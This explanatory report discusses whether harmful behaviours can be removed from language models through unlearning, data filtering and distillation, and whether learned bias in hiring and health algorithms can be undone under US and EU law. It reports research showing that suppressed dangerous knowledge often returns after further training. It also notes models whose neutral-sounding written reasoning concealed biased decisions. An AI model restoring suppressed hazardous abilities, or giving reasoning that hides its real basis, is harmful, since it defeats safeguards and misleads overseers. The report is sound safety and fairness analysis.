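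The results are persuasive because all four versions of a model had the same target. Without the refusals, each would have gone through the same three training stages in the same order. But the versions diverged within a few steps. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 if they had come last. The damage to the models' maths scores also varied with the order, by more than 20 per cent in some cases. In nearly every test, unlearning was slowest when the model had learned the refusals last.

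The training order also affected how thoroughly a model forgot. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a model on two differently worded versions of the same unsafe answers, then made it unlearn one version. This made the other version much less likely too, but only for two of the six training orders they tried.

These results leave open unlearning methods that use the remaining data, require preparation during training, or take the model's training history into account. A company that trained its own model knows that history and could use it. Our employer, which fine-tuned another company's base model, may know only the last stage.

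## Can a harmful behaviour be removed from a model?

A company can usually make a language model stop showing a harmful behaviour in ordinary use, but the methods that need less training tend to hide what the model has learned without removing it. In tests, a little further training has often brought most of it back. Two methods are more durable, but both involve largely or completely retraining a model, and researchers have tried them only on fairly small models.

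### Deleting data and enforcing a policy

A company that has to delete data starts from a list of records, and a model retrained without them shows what the result should be. An order to remove a behaviour, such as "the chatbot must not help anyone make a bomb", comes with no such list. Somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also much ordinary chemistry. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) use this ambiguity in *Position* to show that the aim of removal is a policy choice.

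Some researchers want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of specified data, and to use other terms, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for everything else. They accept that for many products it is enough if the system doesn't answer, but argue that this doesn't show the data's influence is gone. Suppose a company trains a model on another developer's worked maths solutions without permission. The company could then teach the model to decline every problem in that collection, but the model would still be better at maths from having trained on the solutions.

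A model's refusal to answer might satisfy a regulator worried about bombs, but it would not remedy the harm to the developer whose solutions the company took.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why removing data and suppressing outputs can't substitute for each other. Suppressing an output leaves the data's influence in the weights. Removing data doesn't guarantee that the output will stop, because models generalise. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw something that looks like Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were people's own photos showing him. A model might also work out the formula of a toxic molecule from high-school chemistry, and removing all high-school chemistry would be a drastic solution.

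### How developers change a model's behaviour

The least invasive method is to filter users' requests or the model's answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues point out that the system as a whole may still need to contain information about the forbidden subject, because the filter has to recognise what it blocks.

Other methods change the weights. A developer can train the model further on better answers, for instance by pairing dangerous questions with "I don't know". *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) uses a trial-and-error version. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each scores 1 if it avoids a list of forbidden terms and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The method kept 98 per cent of the model's general usefulness but reached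 only 11 per cent on the benchmark's measure of unlearning. An answer that conveyed the same fact without using the forbidden terms would also score 1.

Many of the remaining methods fit one formula, which Ren and colleagues set out:

total loss = L_forget + λ × L_retain

Training adjusts the weights to minimise L_forget + λL_retain. L_forget shrinks as the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. L_retain shrinks as the model gets better at predicting a sample of other text, or as its predictions on that sample get closer to the original model's. λ sets how much L_retain counts. If λ is zero, nothing protects the model's other abilities, and if it is very high, the model hardly changes.

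Gradient ascent raises the model's error on unwanted text. Its forget term is the logarithm of that text's probability, which has no lower limit. Halving the probability always reduces the term by about 0.69, whether from 50 to 25 per cent or from one in a million to one in two million. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped producing the text in practice, and this can ruin the rest of the model.

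Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a forget term that levels off as the text to be forgotten becomes less likely. In its simplest setting, the term is 2 × log(1 + r), where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. The term starts at 1.39, falls to 0.81 when the probability has halved, and is only 0.02 when the probability is a hundredth of what it was. It can't go below zero, so lowering the probability further barely reduces it.

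A developer can also apply the formula to the model's internal representations. The forget term pushes those of a dangerous topic in a random direction, while the retain term holds those of other topics in place. Yoon and colleagues call this obfuscation, because it makes the model unreliable on the dangerous topic without making it resemble a model that never learned about that topic.

The most selective approach is to edit only certain weights. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, pair each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same subject. They swap the network's internal signals between the two to find the parts that matter most for the hazardous answer. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, a fifth of the parts accounted for roughly 58 per cent of the effect. The knowledge was therefore concentrated but not confined to one place, as expected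 in a network where concepts overlap. Das and Roy then alter those parts, avoiding as far as possible the directions that other abilities depend on.

Researchers compared four methods on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Correct answers on WMDP | General ability kept |
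|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on the whole model | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 41.3% | 91.2% |
| Disrupting representations | 42.9% | 94.0% |
| Editing selected weights | 38.9% | 95.8% |

Editing selected weights reduced dangerous answers about as much as the other methods did, with the least damage. But WMDP scores are only a rough measure of knowledge. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, while *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right.

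### Is the knowledge gone or only hidden?

A model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but fail to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to distinguish the two. They made models unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. They chose facts that nobody could guess from one another, so the retraining could not have taught the models the facts they were tested on.

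They then divided the model's score by the score of the original model after the same extra training. A result of 100 per cent would mean that unlearning had removed nothing. For facts learned in the models' original training, the results were above 88 per cent. The facts came back even after unlearning strong enough to remove much of the models' other knowledge.

Later tests had similar results. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO, to a Llama model with 3 billion weights. It reports that much of the target knowledge returned after further training on a small part of it, and that in most of the models it returned even after harmless training. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of a model's earlier performance. A business that adapted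 such a model to handle insurance claims might therefore undo the safeguard accidentally.

The recovery can also be quick. O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid earlier techniques for making models resist tampering. Das and Roy found that editing selected weights slowed the recovery, but enough training still restored part of the ability.

Training a model to copy the answers of one that never had the knowledge can still leave much of that knowledge in place. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this under ideal conditions. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another of the same design on English alone. They then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean,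 the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while one still holds most of the knowledge the other never had, which is strong evidence against judging removal by a model's answers alone.

Some results from 2026 are more encouraging. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. Combined with NPO, this method produced a model that recovered the removed text hardly any faster than a model never trained on that text. But *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that models altered with ordinary NPO quickly recovered what had been removed, and its own, more durable method still fell short of retraining. The two papers used different set-ups, so a method's durability in one test is a poor guide to its durability in others.

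A regulator can't ensure that unlearning lasts by setting a target score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared two versions of a model that scored almost the same on the forbidden subject after unlearning, and found that one relearned less of it than the other when trained further. Judged by a target score, they would have seemed equally safe.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that stronger unlearning made knowledge less likely to resurface during a conversation, but attributed this to "behavioral rigidity" rather than real erasure.

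Even when a fact is truly gone from a model, the model may easily deduce it from others. A model that no longer stores the name of someone's grandmother can work it out if it still stores the names of the person's parent and that parent's mother. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calculated which facts would have to be removed to prevent such deductions, sometimes more than ten for a single target fact. None of the four methods it tested on four models removed at least 80 per cent of those facts while keeping the model at least 80 per cent accurate on the rest.

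### What else the model loses

Removal methods vary greatly in how much they harm a model's other abilities. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested methods for removing private information from a Gemma model that handles images and text. Training the model to say "I don't know" gave the best protection: attempts to extract the information succeeded less than 9 per cent of the time. But the model's average score on two general tests dropped to about 35 out of 100.

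General tests can also miss the damage, because they contain few questions close to the forbidden subject, where a model is most likely to lose something useful. A model could keep 95 per cent of its general ability and still be useless to a vaccine researcher. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore adds safe, expert-level questions from neighbouring areas.

The losses may also appear in unexpected areas. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) generated questions separately for each altered model, starting near the removed topic and moving to unrelated ones. It found many harmless questions that the original model answered well but the altered one answered with irrelevant or unintelligible text. A company that relied on standard tests would have missed these failures, which its customers might have noticed.

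### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If knowledge is hard to remove, a developer could try to prevent the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after filtering out text related to biological threats. They used a list of suspect terms to flag documents for removal, and in one version a small classifier then picked out some of the harmless ones to keep. The strictest version discarded about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

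The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). That was more than ten times what models altered after training could withstand. Further training on harmless material quickly restored the knowledge in models treated with the rival methods, but not in the filtered models.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth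 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one thirtieth of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, which is promising for larger models, although the biggest commercial models are far larger than any they tested.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that disrupting the model's representations helped prevent this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood every attack.

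Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavioural tendencies. Removing toxic text from training data did not reliably make models harder to provoke into toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because specialised facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive. If they are right, filtering would do little to stop a chatbot from encouraging a distressed teenager's despair, because doing so requires no specialised knowledge.

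Filtering the training data also cannot change a model that already exists. The filtering is cheap, but the developer would then have to train a new model on the remaining data.

### Training a fresh model on the altered one's answers

Lee, Foote and colleagues propose a remedy that can start from an existing model. The developer suppresses the unwanted ability with a standard unlearning method, then trains a new model, with random starting weights, to imitate the altered model's outputs, a process called distillation. The ability remains hidden in the old model's weights, but the new model mostly doesn't acquire it. In tests on removing Korean, and on removing multiplication and division, the new models relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. Some were almost as slow as models trained without the relevant material.

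Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so the group also tried starting from a partly scrambled copy of the altered one:

starting weights = (1 − α) × altered weights + α × noise

The value of α sets how much the copy is scrambled. At zero, the copy keeps everything in the old model, including what is hidden, and as α approaches one, little of the old model remains. More scrambling made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the copy. At the strongest setting, the removal was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining needs. The developer also had to label only about 0.01 per cent of the training data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

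These savings come from models with about 100 million weights. When the group tried the method on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic model with about 2 billion weights, it slowed the return of dangerous knowledge but lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge by nearly 5 per cent. Other methods involved a similar trade-off. The group attributes its result to the small amount of text it used for the imitation, equal to 0.015 per cent of the model's original training data. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a larger run.

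### What an order to remove a behaviour could require

The word "remove" could refer to at least three standards, and a company could meet one and fail the others.

| What the order demands | What could meet it |
|---|---|
| The service does not give this help to its users | Filters, refusal training or altered weights, if they pass testing |
| The model does not readily regain the ability | Training again on filtered data, or unlearning followed by distillation |
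| The model carries no influence from listed data | Retraining without the data, or an equivalent exact method |

Distillation would not satisfy an order about unlawful data, because the new model would have learned from one built with that data. It is better suited to use-based deletion.

A service can't realistically be expected to block every forbidden output. Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether the developer made reasonable best efforts, rather than seek massive fines whenever a forbidden output still gets through. This standard is sensible for filters, which will always miss something. But on its own it would let a company describe suppression as removal, so the order should specify which one it requires.

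An order that requires durable removal could use Deeb and Roger's measure to limit how much of the original ability may return after a specified amount of further training. The test needs only the original model for comparison, not an expensive retrained one. Even if a model passed, a stronger test might recover more of the ability.

For the largest models, durable removal might cost nearly as much as replacing the model. Filtering requires full retraining, and nobody has shown that distillation saves much at that size. A judge who orders durable removal as a gentler alternative to deletion may in effect be ordering the company to build a new model.

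### Hosted models and public weights

Suppression is more defensible when a company hosts the model on its own servers, because users can send requests but can't change the weights or switch off the filter. The company can also fix any gap it finds for all users at once, as Anthropic did with a new filter before it restored its Fable model in July 2026. Users still find ways around such defences, and anyone who stole the weights would also get the suppressed knowledge.

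Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without a filter and train it further. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model can't include system-level safeguards, so each business that uses it has to add them. The developer can release a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it. An order against the developer would do little about those copies, however well the correction worked.

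The best time to act on such a model is therefore before its release, when the training data can still be filtered. Someone could still add the missing knowledge later. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to carry out 100 steps of further training could probably manage several thousand. They expect finding good training material to be harder. Even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce.

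## Can learned bias be undone?

A company can often reduce a model's bias if it knows what caused it and can change the data or the training. Deleting the model does little by itself, because retraining on the same data will usually bring the bias back. Some well-known repairs only hid the bias, making a model look fair on one test while it still treated groups differently. People must choose a measure of fairness before they can tell whether a repair has worked, and several reasonable measures conflict.

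### How a model learns bias

Training rewards our hiring model for matching recruiters' past decisions. Suppose recruiters invited 60% of capable applicants with unbroken careers, but only 30% of equally capable applicants with employment gaps. The better the model predicts those decisions, the more it will penalise gaps. Women more often take time out to look after children, so the penalty will fall mainly on them, even if the application form doesn't ask about sex.

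The employment gap here is a proxy, a piece of information that partly reveals a trait the form leaves out. Removing the field for gaps may not help. If the form still asks for years since leaving school and years of experience, the model can count years since school against applicants and experience in their favour. Someone who left school 20 years ago and has 14 years' experience then loses points for the six-year gap.

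Ordinary details can also act as proxies for race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés, naming an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. This line alone biased language models' decisions about whom to interview.

Bias can also arise because the data include too few people of one kind. Suppose 95 per cent of the applications came from men. A certificate raises a man's chance of doing the job well by 10 percentage points and a woman's by 30. If certificates are equally common among men and women, and those without one do equally well, a model with a single weight for certificates will settle on the average:

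0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 30 = 11 points

This is nearly right for men but undervalues a woman's certificate by 19 points, though no recruiter was prejudiced.

Finally, the employer may have trained the model to predict the wrong thing. The employer wants good workers but has records only of whom recruiters liked or who stayed longest. If managers drove some groups out by treating them badly, a model that predicts who will stay will give members of those groups lower scores.

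### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

In 2014, Amazon began building programs to review job applicants' résumés. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes the project from the accounts of five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The system rated applicants from one to five stars.

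Amazon's hiring models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those it learned from is almost certain to reproduce the existing workforce.

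Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but the people Dastin interviewed said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The models used 50,000 terms, so there were many possible proxies. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people, with results that seemed almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

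If a regulator had ordered Amazon to destroy all 500 models, the company would still have had the résumés, and training on them again would have produced models that also favoured men. Making the models unlearn a few résumés would not have helped much either. To get a different result, Amazon would have had to change the data, what the models predicted, or how it trained them.

### Which measure of fairness?

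A new model also needs a standard to meet. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in group A and 30 in group B are qualified. A model accepts 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 20 per cent of the unqualified ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 24 of 30 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 10 of 50 | 14 of 70 |
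| Total selected | 50 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which meets one reasonable definition of fairness. But it selects people from group B 0.76 times as often as people from group A. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is generally evidence that a hiring method has an adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not by itself make the method unlawful.

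Being selected also means something different in each group. If q is the share of applicants who are qualified, the share of selected people who are qualified is

0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q))

This gives 80 per cent when q is 0.5 and 63 per cent when q is 0.3. An employer that noticed the difference might start to trust the model's choices from group B less.

Greater accuracy would not remove the conflict. A perfect model would select all 50 qualified people from group A and all 30 from group B, for a ratio of 0.6, further below four-fifths than before. As long as the groups have different shares of qualified people, no model that selects anyone can simultaneously equalise the selection rates, the error rates and the share of selected people who are qualified.

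All of this assumes that the count of qualified applicants is correct. If group B had 50 qualified people but past recruiters had wrongly recorded 20 of them as unqualified, the error rates in the table would be wrong, and a model that matched the records perfectly would repeat the recruiters' mistakes.

An order to "remove the bias", with no further detail, lets the company pick whichever measure of bias its model already passes. The order should name the measure, the groups to compare and the source of the records used to judge whether a decision is correct.

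### A repair that addressed the cause

A health-care algorithm shows how much the choice of measure can matter. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

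The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the middle of the range of scores, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. If the hospital had instead chosen equally sick patients from both groups, Black patients' share of those automatically chosen would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

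Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. A model that accurately predicted costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was chronic conditions that flared up. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost model. But it was better at finding sick patients, which was the purpose of the programme.

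The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The repaired version used the same kind of model and the same information about each patient.

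Some of that improvement is almost automatic, because the model was trained to predict patients' health and then judged by their health. Medical records may also miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor. Even so, the result is strong evidence that a company can repair a bias when it knows the cause. The researchers could find the cause because they had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and target, along with data on what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get all of this information.

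Our employer would have a harder time finding a better target for its model to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hiring algorithms often predict past employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which can be biased. The employer could instead measure how accurately workers pack orders, but it would have no such data on the people with employment gaps whom it turned away. To get data on such applicants, it might have to hire some whom the model would reject.

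### Repairs that hid the bias

Other researchers tried to remove bias from a model's internal numbers. Much of the early work was on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. Embeddings trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Researchers measured this kind of bias by subtracting the numbers for "she" from those for "he" to get a gender direction, then checking how far other words lay along it. One repair set that distance to zero for words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Another put most of the gender information into a single number during training, so that developers could discard that number.

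In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words that were most gender-biased before each repair and used a program to sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters still matched the words' original gender associations 92.5 per cent of the time after the repair to finished embeddings and 85.6 per cent after the repair during training, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

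Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier could learn from such groupings to prefer men without using the words "he" or "she". Their experiments did not test a hiring system, and developers have since moved from these embeddings to much larger language models. But the results explain why Amazon's edits to individual terms were a weak fix.

Something similar happened when developers trained language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave twelve models short texts in African American English or standardised American English and asked the models about the writers. None of the texts mentioned race, and in one set of tests the two texts in each pair had the same meaning.

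In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text in the defendant's words, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of the others. When choosing between death and life imprisonment for murderers, they chose death for 27.7 per cent of those who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of the others. No court would decide a case this way, but the test isolates the effect of dialect.

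Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on people's ratings, with GPT-3.5, which was. They scored the adjectives each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about African Americans openly, the average score rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect hinted at race, it hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The training had improved what the model said about race, but not how it judged people who wrote in the dialect.

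### What tests of newer models find

Models newer than GPT-3.5 behave differently when the only clue to race is a name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5 chose applicants with white-sounding names for a first interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Some showed no clear gap, while others favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3.01 points. Most of the newer models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

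Gao and colleagues think developers' training first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutral. That history is uncertain because the test included only one model from 2023, but these models clearly no longer show the old bias against Black names in this task.

The bias against dialect has not been undone. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, early in 2026. All nineteen were more likely to rate people hireable if they had Black-sounding names, by about 3 percentage points on average. But when the same introduction was written in African American dialect, all nineteen were less likely to rate the writer hireable, by about 30 points on average. The dialect test used only fifteen pairs of introductions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

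Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors can most easily see. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the scores, but few people test for dialect bias. A model could therefore pass an audit that used only names, even if it does much more harm through dialect.

Bias also depends on the kind of decision, so a model may invite women to interview as often as men and still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The two versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills. Every model's average estimate was 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.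 When both versions had the same descriptions, the gap remained in only some models.

Realistic details can also bring back a bias that seemed to have gone. In simple tests, Karvonen and Marks could prevent discrimination by telling models not to discriminate. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or said that only the top 10 per cent of candidates should get interviews, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning sounded neutral and showed no sign of the bias.

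Anyone checking a repair should test the model on the decisions it will make in use, with realistic applications and several kinds of clues to people's identity.

### Repairs before, during and after training

Researchers usually sort repairs by when a company makes them. The table combines the descriptions in two reviews, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), with the main drawbacks of each approach.

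| When | What the company changes | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The data, for example by giving some records more weight | Works with almost any kind of model | The effect on accuracy is hard to predict |
| During training | The goal of training, so that unfairness counts as an error | Usually gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness | Requires retraining, and somebody must set the balance |
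| After training | The model's scores or decisions | Avoids the cost of retraining | May mean treating people differently because of their group |

The certificate example shows that a repair before training can make a model less accurate for one group. If the employer gives women's applications enough extra weight to count as much as men's, the model will value a certificate at 20 points, halfway between the accurate values of 10 for men and 30 for women. It will undervalue a woman's certificate by 10 points instead of 19, but overvalue a man's by 10 instead of 1. Separate certificate values for men and women would be accurate for both, but the model would have to use each applicant's sex.

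During training, the employer could have the program minimise

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups

where λ sets how much fairness counts. A high λ can remove the penalty for employment gaps, but it may also reduce the weight of useful information, such as warehouse experience, if one group has more of it.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce dialect bias through further training. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to give a tweet the same scores for traits such as intelligence whether it was in African American or standard English. This reduced the bias on some traits when the model judged tweets one at a time. But when it judged both versions together, as it might for an employer comparing applicants, the improvement did not hold for every trait. Before this training,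 such comparisons had made the bias worse across the models they tested.

A repair after training can be as simple as moving the cut-off. In the example with groups A and B, the employer could give two of group A's 50 places to group B. It would then select 48 people from group A and 40 from group B, a ratio of 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it chose the people to swap at random, it would expect to select about 62.6 qualified people instead of 64. That is a small loss for the employer, but two people in group A lose their places, and on average at least one of them is qualified.

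Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's internal signals while it ran. They found the direction that best separated signals for Black and white candidates, and another for men and women. If the average value along the race direction is 2 for one group and 6 for the other, the edit sets it to 4 for everyone. The edit cut the gaps in interview rates to under 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually under 1. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was their college.

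The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than half a point for some Gemma and Mistral models, and by 1 to 3.7 points for newer Gemma models. The method resembles the old repair to word embeddings, but this evidence is better because the researchers measured the hiring decisions themselves. They did not test dialect. The edit also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without it gets the original bias back.

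Some critics would reject all of these repairs because they object to letting a model make the decision at all. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 algorithms that people had campaigned against. Their owners had abandoned 24 of them. One algorithm, in Arkansas, had cut the hours of home care that disabled people received, and officials could not explain why. Improving its accuracy across groups would not have enabled them to explain the cuts.

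### What US law lets an employer correct

American employment law can require an employer to reduce a disparity while restricting how it does so. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids deliberate discrimination. It also forbids practices that disproportionately exclude a group, even unintentionally (known as disparate impact), unless the employer can show that they are related to the job and necessary for the business.

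Since 1991 the same law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model's score would probably count as a test result, so the employer would take a serious legal risk by moving two places from group A to group B, or by weighting men's and women's certificates differently.

Changing what the model predicts is legally safer because the same rule then applies to everyone. The legal risk of repairs during training falls in between, since the employer uses data on race or sex to set the weights, but the finished model scores each applicant without that data. The Supreme Court has not decided whether such repairs are lawful.

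The closest ruling is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Court held that this was deliberate discrimination against those who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to everyone.

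An employer that deletes a biased model and builds a better one for next year's applicants is in a stronger position than one that discards a ranking it has already produced. An order should state which of these it requires, and whether people the old model ranked highly keep their places.

### Finding the cause and a better alternative

Applicants who claim disparate impact must normally identify the practice that caused it, but Title VII lets a court treat a decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. Applicants screened by a neural network might therefore succeed by showing that the model as a whole excludes them, without finding the responsible weights. The employer needs more information than that to make a lasting repair.

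Even if the employer proves that its business needs the model, the applicants can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. For our hiring model, that might be a version that ignores employment gaps and predicts performance just as well. This rule suits machine learning because a developer can train many versions with similar accuracy and compare how they treat each group. The rule can, in effect, require the employer to replace a model even if no one orders the old one destroyed.

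The applicants would usually need access to the employer's data to find such a version. The employer could search more easily but might fear that a search would create evidence against it. If it chose among equally accurate models by their effect on each race, a rejected applicant might also call that a racial decision.

### Measuring bias requires sensitive data

A company can't compare outcomes by race if it doesn't know anyone's race. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC had to infer unequal errors partly from the neighbourhoods where alerts occurred. Names and postcodes allow rough guesses about race, but errors in these guesses may also differ between groups.

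European law restricts the use of sensitive data to correct bias. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data on race, religion, health and some other sensitive traits, though not sex or age. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include hiring software, to look for and reduce harmful bias in their data. It lets them use sensitive data for this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. They must also protect the sensitive data, not share it with other companies, and erase it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

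This protects applicants' privacy but makes later checks harder. If a regulator questions a repair a year later, the company may have to collect the sensitive data again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, and to companies that use them as well as those that build them.

### The federal retreat since 2025

The US government has largely stopped enforcing the rules on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing them a low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close by the end of September any pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding.

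Congress has not changed Title VII, so job applicants can still sue. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Some local rules also remain, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools but doesn't require employers to fix a tool that does badly.

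The retreat therefore shifts much of the work of proving bias and proposing a repair to applicants who cannot see the model. If they win a disparate-impact case under Title VII, they may receive back pay, but not punitive damages or damages for distress. The most valuable part of the judgment for later applicants may be the terms on which the employer can use a model again.

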